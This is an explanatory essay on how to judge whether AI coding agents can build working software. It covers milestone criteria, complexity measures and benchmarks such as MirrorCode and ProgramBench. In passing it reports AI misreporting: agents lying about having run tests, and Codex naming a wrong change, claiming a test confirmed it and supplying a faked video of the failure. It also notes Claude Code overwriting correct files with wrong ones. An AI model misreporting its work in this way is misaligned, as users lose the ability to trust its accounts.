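# How to judge whether AI can build working software: complexity, robustness and reliability as milestone criteria

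## What is being claimed when someone says AI can build working software?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs. Since 2025 many programmers have used them as coding agents, which can read and write files, run commands and act on the results over many steps. People disagree about how good these agents are, and have made forecasts and placed bets on whether AI will reach particular milestones. A milestone is a stated level of ability that a system either reaches or does not, such as building a 10,000-line program without bugs. To settle these disagreements, people need a criterion, an observable condition that both sides accept as showing that AI has reached the milestone. Much of the disagreement about AI and software arises because people don't fully state their criteria.

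*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) makes one such claim, and drew around 50 million views on the social network X in February 2026. Matt Shumer, head of the start-up OthersideAI, describes a working day that involves telling a model in plain English what an app should do and roughly how it should look, then leaving the computer for four hours. In this account, the model writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons, fixes whatever looks or feels wrong, and reports back once the app meets the model's own standards. Shumer then tests the app and writes that "it's usually perfect."

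The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, soon responded in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" and objected that Shumer had given no data to show that the latest systems can write whole complex apps without errors. Marcus also pointed out that a well-known measurement by METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI agents can complete, uses success half the time as its standard. Another of Marcus's examples came from the journalist Kelsey Piper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted correctly pronounced English speech sounds from Piper's app and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong. Yet Marcus conceded that something had changed, and quoted a programmer friend who could now describe a program, let the system go and "sometimes!" get the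 right answer.

Shumer and Marcus disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Shumer wrote "usually" and Marcus's friend wrote "sometimes". Marcus was attacking the stronger idea that AI can build apps without errors, which Shumer nearly asserted when he wrote "no corrections needed". Neither reported how many apps were built, how many faults they had, or who found them. Marcus's demand for data is fair because Shumer's evidence is one person's experience, but the folder of ruined sound files is also a single case.

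### Specifications, bugs and tests

Suppose a small clinic wants a booking system. The manager writes a page of requirements: patients can book, move and cancel appointments on a website; reception sees each day's list; no doctor has two patients at the same time; every patient gets a reminder the day before. That page is a specification, a description of what a program must do. A specification can also be a set of tests or an existing program to imitate. A bug is a fault that makes the program behave differently from what its specification requires. The manager's page leaves a good deal out, such as whether the program should move patients to another day when a doctor falls ill or only warn reception. Two people could watch the program do either and disagree about whether they had seen a bug.

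Programmers look for bugs with tests, which are small pieces of code that run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. For example, a test might book the 10:00 slot for one patient, try to book it for another, and check that the program rejects the second booking. In many programming languages, some faults surface earlier, because the code must first be compiled, or translated by another program into instructions the machine can execute, and the compiler rejects badly formed code. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, argued that these automatic checks help explain why AI has advanced faster in programming than in law or medicine. An AI company can repeatedly let a model attempt a programming task, run the tests and reward success, with no human marking the work.

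Passing a test shows that a program is right in a case somebody thought to test, so it matters who wrote the test. An agent that writes both the program and its tests can misread the specification the same way in both. Kahn notes that agents also sometimes lie about having run tests. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Luu describes asking OpenAI's agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named the wrong change and reported that a test confirmed it. When Luu asked for a video, Codex supplied a convincing recording from an artificial browser set-up designed to fake the failure. Luu discovered this only by trying the program by hand. Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu still thought the whole exercise had saved a lot of time.

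For this reason evaluators like to use hidden tests, which check a program's behaviour automatically and are kept from the builder during the work. The clinic's equivalent would be a list of forty situations that the manager keeps in a drawer until the program is finished.

An agent also needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and working loop. The harness runs the commands the model proposes, returns any error messages and prompts the model for the next step. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use in November 2025. He credits the pairing of their harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

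### Marcus's criterion, word by word

Marcus had proposed a criterion almost four years before the exchange with Shumer. In May 2022 Elon Musk predicted artificial general intelligence by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, using five tasks as the test. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, helped compile them, according to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. The fourth task requires AI to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a natural-language specification or from conversation with a non-expert user. Gluing together code from existing libraries, which programmers publish for others to reuse, does not count. Marcus and others have since based further bets and forecasting questions on the wording of this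 task.

It is a serious attempt at precision, with a number in it, and nearly every word still leaves a choice to the judge.

"AI" could mean a model alone or a model in its harness. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus gives that title to Claude Code and insists that it is not a pure language model, because leaked source code showed a 3,167-line component of conventional if-then rules at its centre. The 2022 wording plainly allows such a hybrid, but a test of what language models can do by themselves would have to exclude it. There is also the question of whether AI has met the milestone if outsiders cannot try the system that built the program. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos, and called it too dangerous to release, as Willison (2026) recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. A question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money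 on forecasts, avoids this problem. *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able*, about writing a sophisticated 2,000-line program, counts only systems that its author can use for less than about $50.

To "construct" a program might mean writing it in one pass without running it, which no human programmer does. It might equally mean the whole loop that Shumer describes, in which the agent writes the code, runs it, finds faults and fixes them. Manifold's question *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, which is based directly on Marcus's sentence, uses the second meaning. Its author, who will also judge the outcome, allows tests, follow-up questions and several submissions, much as a client would allow a hired consultant.

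"Bug-free" is the hardest word to judge. Tests can reveal bugs, but for a program of any size they cannot show that none remain, because the possible inputs outnumber any list of tests. A mathematical proof can establish that code meets its specification, but proofs take so much labour that programmers have attempted them for only a tiny fraction of software, and a proof is only as good as the specification behind it. The Manifold question calls "bug-free" both "silly" and "untestable", and asks instead for no more bugs than a human's version would contain, with a personal impression deciding how many small bugs equal a serious one. A judge can apply that standard, but it is far lower than the one Marcus wrote.

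"More than 10,000 lines" doesn't specify which lines count, and tests, comments and automatically generated files can make up a large share of a project. If a careful programmer wrote the clinic's system in 6,000 lines and a careless one wrote it in 15,000, only the worse program would qualify.

A "natural language specification" could be the manager's single page or a hundred pages that describe every screen. The longer document leaves less for the AI to guess but moves more of the work to the person. The 2,000-line question on Manifold started with a limit of 500 words, which its author found from experience to be too few and raised to 3,000. The author also reserved the right to add unwritten requirements, such as that the program runs and that a person can use its interface, but promised to be generous to the AI in close cases.

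Marcus's alternative, "interactions with a non-expert user", leaves open how much help the user may give. A receptionist can report that Tuesday's list is empty but cannot suggest how to repair the database. A receptionist who makes enough of these reports has become the tester. It is also unclear who counts as a non-expert. Shumer writes requests in plain English, but he has spent six years building an AI company, so he may ask for very different things, and notice very different things when trying the app, than a clinic manager would.

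Taken literally, Marcus's exclusion of libraries would disqualify most professional work, because almost every modern program relies on them. The clinic's program would use them for its database, its web server and probably its calendar. The judge of the Manifold question wondered whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly (code written almost at the level of the machine). The judge dropped the clause and accepts libraries at the rate human programmers use them. Marcus more likely meant to rule out a thin layer of code that joins large ready-made parts.

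"Reliably" could mean succeeding at the same request ten times or at ten different requests, and in the second case someone must specify how much the requests differ. The Manifold judge will accept an agent that handles typical projects such as websites, even if it fails at highly secure code. Marcus complained in 2026 that no system could do every five-hour task that humans can do, which implies a much wider range of tasks.

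The sentence contains nothing about cost, so a system that needed a month and $200,000 of computing to build the clinic's website would pass.

### One booking system, two verdicts

Imagine that a coding agent takes the manager's page, asks six questions and delivers a program the same afternoon for $40. The agent's first attempt produced a website that would not load, so this is its second. The program has 13,000 lines, including 4,000 lines of tests that the agent wrote for itself, and uses a published calendar library. In the second week, two patients press "confirm" in the same second and both get the same slot. The manager reports the bug, and the agent fixes it in ten minutes.

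Two honest judges apply Marcus's criterion. They agree that a model with its harness counts as AI, that a one-page specification is fair and that the price is reasonable.

| Choice | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 13,000 lines | 9,000 lines, because tests are not part of the product |
| Correctness | One bug in two weeks, no worse than a contractor's work | The page forbade double booking and the program allowed it |
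| Help | Any client answers questions and reports faults | The manager found the bug, so the manager did part of the job |
| Libraries | Normal professional practice | The calendar is the core of the program, and other people wrote it |
| Frequency | The agent delivered, and a second try cost almost nothing | One attempt in two failed |
| Verdict | Met | Not met |

Both judges have the facts right. The second is closer to Marcus's words, since a program that has double-booked a doctor is hard to call bug-free. The first judges the agent as people judge human programmers, and nobody would conclude from one such fault that a contractor cannot build software. More evidence about this program would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what to count.

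### Once, usually, dependably

The claim that AI can build working software may mean that a system has built a working program once, that it usually does so, or that people can depend on it to do so. These claims need different evidence, but writers switch between them, often within a paragraph.

One honestly reported success is enough to show that AI can build working software. But it is very weak evidence that another user, such as a clinic, would succeed, because people usually publish the attempts that worked and not the ones that failed.

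Shumer's "usually perfect" describes the normal outcome, and better evidence for a similar claim has appeared since. Willison had avoided using Claude Code daily because it needed correcting too often, but he reports that with Opus 4.5 it came to do "generally the right thing" by default. *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, telling investors that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December. Professionals would not rely on a tool for their daily work if it mostly failed. But these users are experienced enough to tell when an agent has gone wrong, and the Spotify engineers in Nolan's account ask for bug fixes and new features in an existing product, which is a different task from building a whole program from a page of prose.

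The clinic has no programmer, so it can depend on an agent only if it can use the agent's work without checking it. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, the software trainer Jason Gorman (2026) warns against assuming that this level of reliability is only a small step away. Going from 90% to 99% reliability cuts failures from ten in a hundred to one, and Gorman holds that this tenfold improvement is as hard as reaching 90% was, with 99.9% as hard again. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate of effort comes from experience with high-integrity software, and progress in AI need not follow the same curve.

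How much a person needs to be able to depend on a program also varies with what it is for. Alex Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, accepts that nobody has to read the code of a prototype or a personal program, but argues that people cannot own software they do not understand. A similar difference probably explains why Marcus, looking back on 2025, concluded that agents had not turned out to be reliable, while Willison says they became "reliable enough" in November of that year. Willison was asking whether an expert could work with them every day, while Marcus was asking whether anyone could trust them.

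An agent can become riskier to depend on as it gets programs right more often. Marcus's programmer friend thought that systems become more dangerous as they come closer to appearing right, because people relax. Kahn also expects human reviewers to grow complacent as errors become rarer. Suppose an agent writes one program for each of 100 clinics, and 90 of the programs are sound. The clinics know this rate, so they all check their programs and catch eight of the ten bad ones, which leaves two clinics with faulty software. If the agent improves to 95 sound programs and the clinics stop checking, five clinics end up with faulty software.

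## What makes a piece of software complex?

Marcus's 10,000 lines are a measure of complexity, meaning how hard a program is to build and understand. Line counts are popular because they take a computer only a second, but programmers have distrusted them for decades. Careless code and loose rules about what to count both inflate them. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that three engineers and their agents brought to around a million lines in five months, but that total includes documentation and internal tools.

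When people wrote all the code, length was still a fair rough guide to complexity, because few would write a million lines that weren't needed. AI agents can write that much in a week. Two web browsers from January 2026 show how much weaker a guide length has become.

### Two browsers

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, announced that its agents had built a web browser from scratch. A browser must read a page's text and structure from HTML, style them according to CSS rules, work out where everything goes on the screen, and usually run the page's JavaScript programs.

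This browser, FastRender, began as a side project of Cursor engineer Wilson Lin. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 agents worked on it simultaneously at the peak. Planning agents split the browser into tasks, and worker agents wrote the code. Lin could stop a run but not steer it, and the longest run lasted about a week. The agents had copies of the official web standards, compared screenshots of their pages with correct ones, and got error messages from the Rust compiler, which catches many faults. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026) names GPT-5.2 as the model and quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that the browser "kind of works".

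Sources give four figures for FastRender's size. Cursor's announcement gave over 1 million lines, and Truell's post, as quoted by the critic nindalf on the forum Hacker News, gave more than 3 million. Willison put it at about 1.6 million. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor while grappling with* (Buntz, 2026) reported that in April the company's chief operating officer spoke of 1.3 million lines in six days. The figures may come from different dates or include different files. Each is at least 100 times Marcus's threshold of 10,000 lines.

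For a few days it was unclear whether FastRender worked. On 16 January, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code would not compile and produced 34 errors. They checked the last 100 commits (saved changes), found none that compiled cleanly, and suspected that the browser had never compiled. Wilson Lin replied on Hacker News that the harness can leave the code incomplete for a time before it settles. Lin said the code was in this state when Cursor published, and that a newer version fixed the problem.

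By 19 January FastRender had build instructions, and Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they worked for him. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons lacked their styling and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible apart from a misdrawn quotation mark. In the interview a few days later, FastRender loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. An agent had decided to disable JavaScript while that part was unfinished.

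embedding-shapes was right about the published code and that Cursor should have offered a version people could run. The screenshots in Cursor's announcement cast doubt on the suspicion that FastRender had never compiled. Lin told Willison that the system tolerates small temporary errors because insisting on perfect commits would delay all the other agents. The project had nearly 30,000 commits by then, so a hundred consecutive broken ones are a small sample. The same project failed and then passed the most basic criterion in software within three days, so a judge's verdict would have depended on the day they downloaded the code.

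The critic then built a rival browser under rules listed in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC* (embedding-shape, 2026). It had to be finished in three days, use no third-party Rust libraries and only the functions that come with the operating system, run on Windows, macOS and Linux's X11 display system, and show some real websites. One person directed one Codex agent, and the result was about 20,000 lines, roughly 14,000 for the browser engine with its X11 support and 6,000 for Windows and macOS. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, opened the same blog in it and found everything in the right place except for one missing image. Willison had assumed that a browser would take millions of lines and an elaborate team of agents.

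FastRender is about 80 times as long as the short browser. It also attempts more, including a JavaScript engine, and nobody has run both browsers on a large common set of pages, so it is unclear how much of the extra code adds ability. On the one page that Willison tried in both, the short browser did about as well. The comparison shows that programs can't be ranked by line count. It doesn't show that one agent beats 2,000, because a skilled engineer steered the work on the short browser and nobody steered the work on FastRender. Line count is also unreliable as a threshold. If a bet required 15,000 lines, whether the short browser qualified would depend on whether the Windows and macOS code counted. An agent could also reach the threshold just by writing more lines.

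In the 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, distinguished essential complexity, which belongs to the problem, from accidental complexity, which comes from the tools and methods people use to solve it. In the clinic's booking system, the rule that no doctor sees two patients at once is essential, while converting dates from the website's format to the database's is accidental. Brooks argued that better tools remove only the accidental part, so even removing all of it would make programmers ten times as productive only if it took up at least nine-tenths of the work. He thought it already took up less than that.

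A browser's essential complexity comes from the web standards, and both projects had to deal with them. FastRender's extra lines reflect essential complexity where they cover more of the standards, but any duplicated or unused code among them is accidental complexity that the agents added. A line count includes both kinds without separating them.

### Branches and connections

Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, published in 1976, ignores length and measures how much a piece of code branches. The clinic's program might contain this function:

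```python
def book(slot, patient):
    if slot.patient is None:
        slot.patient = patient
        message = "Booked"
    else:
        message = "Please choose another time"
    if patient.phone:
        send_text(patient.phone, message)
    return message
```

McCabe's method for measuring the function's complexity is to draw each step as a point, or node, and each possible move to a next step as an arrow, or edge. There are six nodes: the question whether the slot is free, the booking, the refusal, the question whether the patient has a phone, the text message and the return. The seven edges are two from the first question, one each from the booking and the refusal to the second question, two from the second question, and one from the text message to the return. McCabe's formula is M = E − N + 2P, where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate diagrams,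 which is one for a single function. So M = 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. A shortcut is to count the yes-or-no questions and add one. McCabe suggested 10 as a sensible upper limit for one function.

M is a reasonable guide to how many tests a function needs, but it can miss the hardest faults. This function allows the clinic's double booking because two copies of it can run at once, and both can find the slot free before either fills it. Adding a lock that makes the second patient's request wait corrects the fault but leaves M at 3.

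M is also a poor measure of a whole program's complexity. Each function has its own diagram, so the program's total is the number of yes-or-no questions plus the number of functions, and splitting one long function into ten clear ones raises it. The formula also leaves out the connections between functions.

Programmers call those connections coupling. Two parts are coupled if a change to one can require a change to the other. In the clinic's program, moving an appointment affects the doctor's day, reception's list and the reminder. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred parts form 4,950, so a large program is manageable only if most pairs are not coupled. Programmers estimate coupling by counting how many other parts each part uses, but no single measure has become standard.

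Coupling seems to make software tasks harder for agents. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set agents 200 tasks from 24 open-source Python projects, each to write a feature that the researchers had removed. Adding a feature to an existing project took an average of 790 lines across about 16 files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for SWE-bench, an older benchmark made up mostly of bug fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the SWE-bench tasks and 11.0% of the FeatureBench ones. Its most common error was to use a name that the code had not defined, typically because it had edited one file without restoring the references in others. It also tended to guess what other files contained instead of opening them. However, the results don't separate the effect of coupling from that of length, because Opus 4.5 passed fewer tests as features got longer, and longer features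 usually involve more files.

Models have improved since, but they still score lower on large changes. In October 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark of changes to existing codebases. Its reference solutions touch 67% more files than those of the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one, while Grok 4.7 dropped from 47.6% to 28.6%. Cognition also made the marking stricter, which must account for part of the fall. The scores are weighted marks for quality, not percentages of tasks completed.

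### Adding a feature or building it from nothing

If coupling makes software hard, a feature should be easier to write on its own than inside a large codebase. FeatureBench allows a rough check of this. In most of its tasks, the agent adds a feature to the project it came from. In the others, the agent sees none of the project and builds the feature from a description and a list of the functions it must provide. The table gives the share of tasks in which every test passed.

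| Model and harness | Added to existing code | Built from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex in Codex | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 in OpenHands | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in OpenHands | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands | 3.6% | 2.9% |

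Zhou and colleagues conclude that building a feature from nothing is substantially harder than adding one to existing code, because no surrounding code shows how it should fit. The evidence is thin. The percentages fit a split of 166 additions and 34 features built from nothing, so 5.9% is two tasks, and one more success would have closed the gap for Claude Code. Three of the seven set-ups did slightly better when building from nothing, and four passed a larger share of the individual tests. Perhaps only the stronger models could use the hints in the existing code.

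Those hints were also unusually helpful because the researchers had removed each feature from a finished project, leaving code that was already structured to support it. A clinic that wants to add video appointments to a five-year-old booking system would be starting with code that wasn't structured for them.

In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers let the agents see the tests used to grade their code on a sample of 30 tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex's success rate rose from 20% to 63.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 10% to 60%. Visible tests help an agent find its mistakes, and they may also lead it to write code that works only for those cases. But the size of the increase suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working out exactly what the feature had to do, which Brooks would have called essential.

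### Behaviours and working weeks

A judge could also count the things a program has to do, but people would first have to agree on what counts as one thing. The clinic manager's page lists "Patients can cancel" as a single item, while a tester might split it into four: the slot reopens, the reminder stops, reception's list changes, and past appointments can't be cancelled.

A reference program, an existing program for the new one to imitate, removes much of this vagueness because anyone can run it and see what it does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the *MirrorCode* benchmark on this idea with METR. An agent gets a program that it can run but not inspect, along with the documentation and some example tests, and has no internet access. It must write a new program, in a language the evaluators choose, whose output exactly matches the original's. Each of the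 25 target programs has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI hides about a third of them from the agent. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test. The evaluators run the new program in an environment without the original, so it cannot produce its output by calling the original.

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for handling evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Gotree has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code in the language Go, and Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Epoch AI describes the task as solved, but reports in a footnote that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for editing dates, which makes gotree a near miss under the benchmark's own rule.

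Epoch AI published its first full results in June 2026. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest, although one attempt at a large target ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Apple's configuration language Pkl, one of the targets, has 61,000 lines. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the researchers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since June, so 56% probably understates what AI could do by December. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows most attempts ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write), so its scores are not comparable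 with the June ones.

Length predicts difficulty quite well here, as it did in FeatureBench. In both benchmarks, the lines counted are from programs written by people, who had little reason to pad them. If a milestone has to include a line count, it would be better to specify the length of a human-written reference program than the length of the AI's code.

However, a program with many behaviours is not always complex. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that MirrorCode's targets are mostly collections of standalone functions with little architecture. Forty commands that hardly interact are closer to forty small programs than to one large one. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a toolkit like gotree, but less so for the interpreters among the targets (programs that run other programs), because their parts depend heavily on each other.

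The time a skilled person would need to build a piece of software reflects its length, branching, coupling and behaviours together. METR uses this time in its measurements of AI agents, known as time horizons. However, it depends heavily on the person. The upper estimate for gotree is more than eight times the lower, and an engineer who knows evolutionary biology would presumably finish sooner than one who has to learn what the commands are for. Buntz reports that a small team built the Netscape browser in about six months in the 1990s, and that the first version of Chrome took about 29 months. Comparing those figures with FastRender's six days overstates the agents' achievement, because both of the older teams delivered browsers that the public could use.

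Working time also mixes volume with difficulty. Writing forty routine commands takes a person weeks even if none of them is hard, but the volume adds little difficulty for an agent. In the discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one commenter expects AI to be less impressive on jobs that would be hard to hand to a giant team of people who each know little about the whole. FastRender could be divided this way, and Lin found that most commits did not conflict because the planning agents had given the workers separate areas. A METR researcher, replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, conceded that MirrorCode was less representative of METR's existing tasks than hoped, and that models seemed to have partly mastered it while it was still in development. Separable, easily checked work that takes a person seventeen weeks is probably easier for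 an agent than one tangled problem that takes a person three.

### Familiar kinds of program

Browsers are among the best-documented programs. Lin chose one because it was ambitious but well specified, and because anyone can see how well it is working. Before Cursor's announcement, Willison had described the public test suites that check browsers against web standards as the "cheat code" for building one. Claude agents have also written a C compiler, which has similar advantages. The models' training data probably also included the source code of several open-source browsers.

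Recall of the original code does not fully explain which programs AI can rebuild. MirrorCode screened its target programs for signs that models could recall their code. AI rebuilt several programs for which the screen found no such signs and failed on some for which it did. Epoch AI still cannot rule out that memory helped. The screen also would not detect familiarity with similar code. A model that had never seen gotree would still have seen plenty of other code that reads and edits trees.

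Tests on companies' private code give some idea of how agents do without that familiarity. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), agents changed systems that are not on the public internet, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers from one system to another. The best set-up, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded 38.8% of the time. This low score doesn't prove that unfamiliarity was to blame, because there were only ten tasks and they differ from MirrorCode's in many other ways. But Specific Labs' explanation, that every firm has its own rules and an agent has to discover them, is plausible.

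A familiar kind of program is probably easier to build than its size suggests. The same is true for people. A programmer who has built three booking systems will build a fourth faster, and the fourth still counts. But an agent that can build a browser may not be able to build software for a clinic, because web standards are public and run to thousands of pages, while some of the clinic's rules may not be written down. For example, two receptionists may be the only people who know that one doctor sees children only on Tuesdays.

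### "From scratch"

Truell described FastRender's engine as "from-scratch in Rust" and listed among its parts HTML parsing and a custom virtual machine to run a page's JavaScript. nindalf found that the project's list of libraries included html5ever and cssparser, which come from the open-source browser Servo, and rquickjs, which connects a program to QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. nindalf concluded that FastRender was just Servo "with extra steps".

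Another participant on Hacker News answered that the Servo code only split HTML into its basic units, matched CSS rules to parts of the page and supplied some low-level structures. Lin agreed that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves and had started removing them, but denied that the agents had merely combined existing libraries, saying they were writing the page model, most of the layout, the painting of the screen and their own JavaScript engine. Lin later told Willison that the instructions had never specified which libraries the agents could use. One agent had brought in QuickJS as a stopgap because the agents' own JavaScript engine was not finished.

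Truell's description was at least partly wrong about HTML parsing and was premature about JavaScript. nindalf was wrong about most of the rest. As Willison pointed out, FastRender's odd mistakes in drawing pages suggest that it was not simply wrapping an existing engine.

Lin proposed that in such cases a library is acceptable if other major browsers use it too, as with Skia for drawing or OpenSSL for encryption. This is sensible because it holds AI to the same standard as professional developers. Every program relies on some existing software, and even the one-agent browser, which was built under stricter rules, left images and text to the operating system.

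Whether using libraries should count against the AI depends on what is being claimed. The clinic's manager wants a system that works, and a calendar library that thousands of people have tested is probably safer than a new one, so using it is good judgement. But a program that borrows QuickJS is no evidence that AI can write a JavaScript engine. The fair approach is to judge only what the libraries don't do, which in FastRender's case is still a large part of a browser.

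Borrowed code can be difficult to exclude from a line count. FastRender's agents used a library called Taffy for two page layout methods, copied its code into the project and then kept changing it. Including the copy credits the agents with lines that people wrote, but leaving it out ignores the agents' changes.

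## How much of the required behaviour must be right before a program counts as working?

Marcus's fourth task requires "bug-free code". Testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove that none remain, as the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970.

Suppose the clinic has five doctors, each with twenty appointment slots a day. If every slot is either free or taken, one day's bookings can be in 2^100 states, about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need forty trillion years to check them all, and it still wouldn't have tested what happens when two patients press "confirm" in the same second. A programmer can learn a great deal from a few hundred well-chosen cases, because the same code handles most of the states, but those cases can miss a fault that occurs only in a combination nobody chose.

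People who judge software therefore replace "bug-free" with a standard they can check. A full standard requires a program to pass every test on a fixed list. A partial standard requires it to pass a set share of them, such as 95%. A human-relative standard, used in the Manifold question about 2029, allows as many faults as a person's version would have. The choice of standard can greatly affect the result. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7% or 87.6% on the same benchmark, depending on who calculated the score.

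### Rebuilding 200 programs

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) applied the full standard to 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the PHP interpreter and the video converter FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of code. As in MirrorCode, an agent must write a program that behaves like an existing one without seeing the original's source code.

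To prepare each task, an agent compiled the source code into an executable, the file that a computer runs. The researchers' pipeline removed the source code and the tests, leaving only the executable and its usage instructions. It copied the executable into a clean environment, so that no leftovers from compiling could reveal how the program worked, and set the file's permissions so that the agents being tested could run it but not read it. These agents had no internet access, because in a trial with access, three of the four models looked up source code on many tasks. They could use any programming language and organise the code however they liked.

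The hidden tests came from the original programs too. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 studied each program and its source code, tried many inputs and recorded the results. A typical test checks that a command prints certain text or creates a certain file. The agent kept adding tests to reach lines of code that earlier tests had not run. An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that only confirmed that the program had exited normally, and the agent revised them. The pipeline then discarded any test that the original program did not pass consistently or that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

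Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing, gives some idea of how thorough these tests are. It averaged 79.7% in a sample of 100 programs, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. However, the tests ran only 13% of the lines in Doxygen, a documentation generator, so a rebuilt Doxygen could pass them all while most of the original's behaviour went unchecked. Even a line that runs during testing can work on one input and fail on another, and John Yang and colleagues accept that a program with a perfect score may still differ from the original on untested inputs.

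None of the nine models tested on ProgramBench fully solved a single task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. The same model solved 56% of MirrorCode's tasks in results Epoch AI published a month later. The two benchmarks use different programs, but they also differ in test access and spending. MirrorCode's agents see about two-thirds of the tests, while ProgramBench's agents see none. Rebuilding gotree for MirrorCode cost $251, while Opus 4.7's ProgramBench runs cost an average of $3.81 per task. ProgramBench's limits of six hours and 1,000 steps rarely ended a run. In 98.1% of all runs the agent chose to stop, and GPT-5.4 typically did so after 17 commands. The first ProgramBench results therefore reflect how early the models stopped as well as what they were able to build.

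The score of zero fully solved tasks stood for less than a week. On 11 May, ProgramBench's official leaderboard, *Can language models rebuild programs from scratch?* (2026), showed that GPT-5.5 had fully solved one task (0.5%) and passed at least 95% of tests on 13.5% of tasks. Lieret (2026) added that the model had solved this task at two effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other.

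### From 7% to 87.6%

Later scores come from Vals AI, a company that tests models independently. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives that model 2%, but the score partly reflects an older model because Fable 5's safeguards redirected requests to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), also from Vals AI, gives the September model 7%, third out of 66, again with older models handling requests after refusals. A mirror of the company's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, at 19%.

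Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 87.6% for Fable 5.1, compared with Vals AI's 7%. The main reason for the gap is that Anthropic counted tests passed, while Vals AI seems to have counted tasks solved. Seven per cent of 200 tasks is 14, and Vals AI's published margin of 1.81 points is the standard error for 14 successes in 200 pass-or-fail attempts. A rebuilt program that passes 760 of its 770 tests raises the average of tests passed but does not count as a solved task. Both figures can be correct. If they are, the model gets most of the behaviour right in most programs but all of it right in only a few.

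Anthropic also removed the six-hour limit and dropped 34 tasks for which the original program had scored below 90% on the hidden tests. On the remaining 166 tasks, it ignored any test that the original failed. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reused the same programs and had similar problems. It removed tests that needed the internet, used too many resources or gave inconsistent results, and ended up with 165 of the 200 programs.

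These exclusions matter more for the full standard than for a partial one. If the original program cannot pass all of its own tests in a given set-up, a perfect copy cannot either. If Vals AI's set-up has the same problem as Anthropic's, the highest possible score would be about 83%. John Yang and colleagues write that a program which fails a test is definitively incorrect, but that is true only if the test gives the same result every time and on every evaluator's machines.

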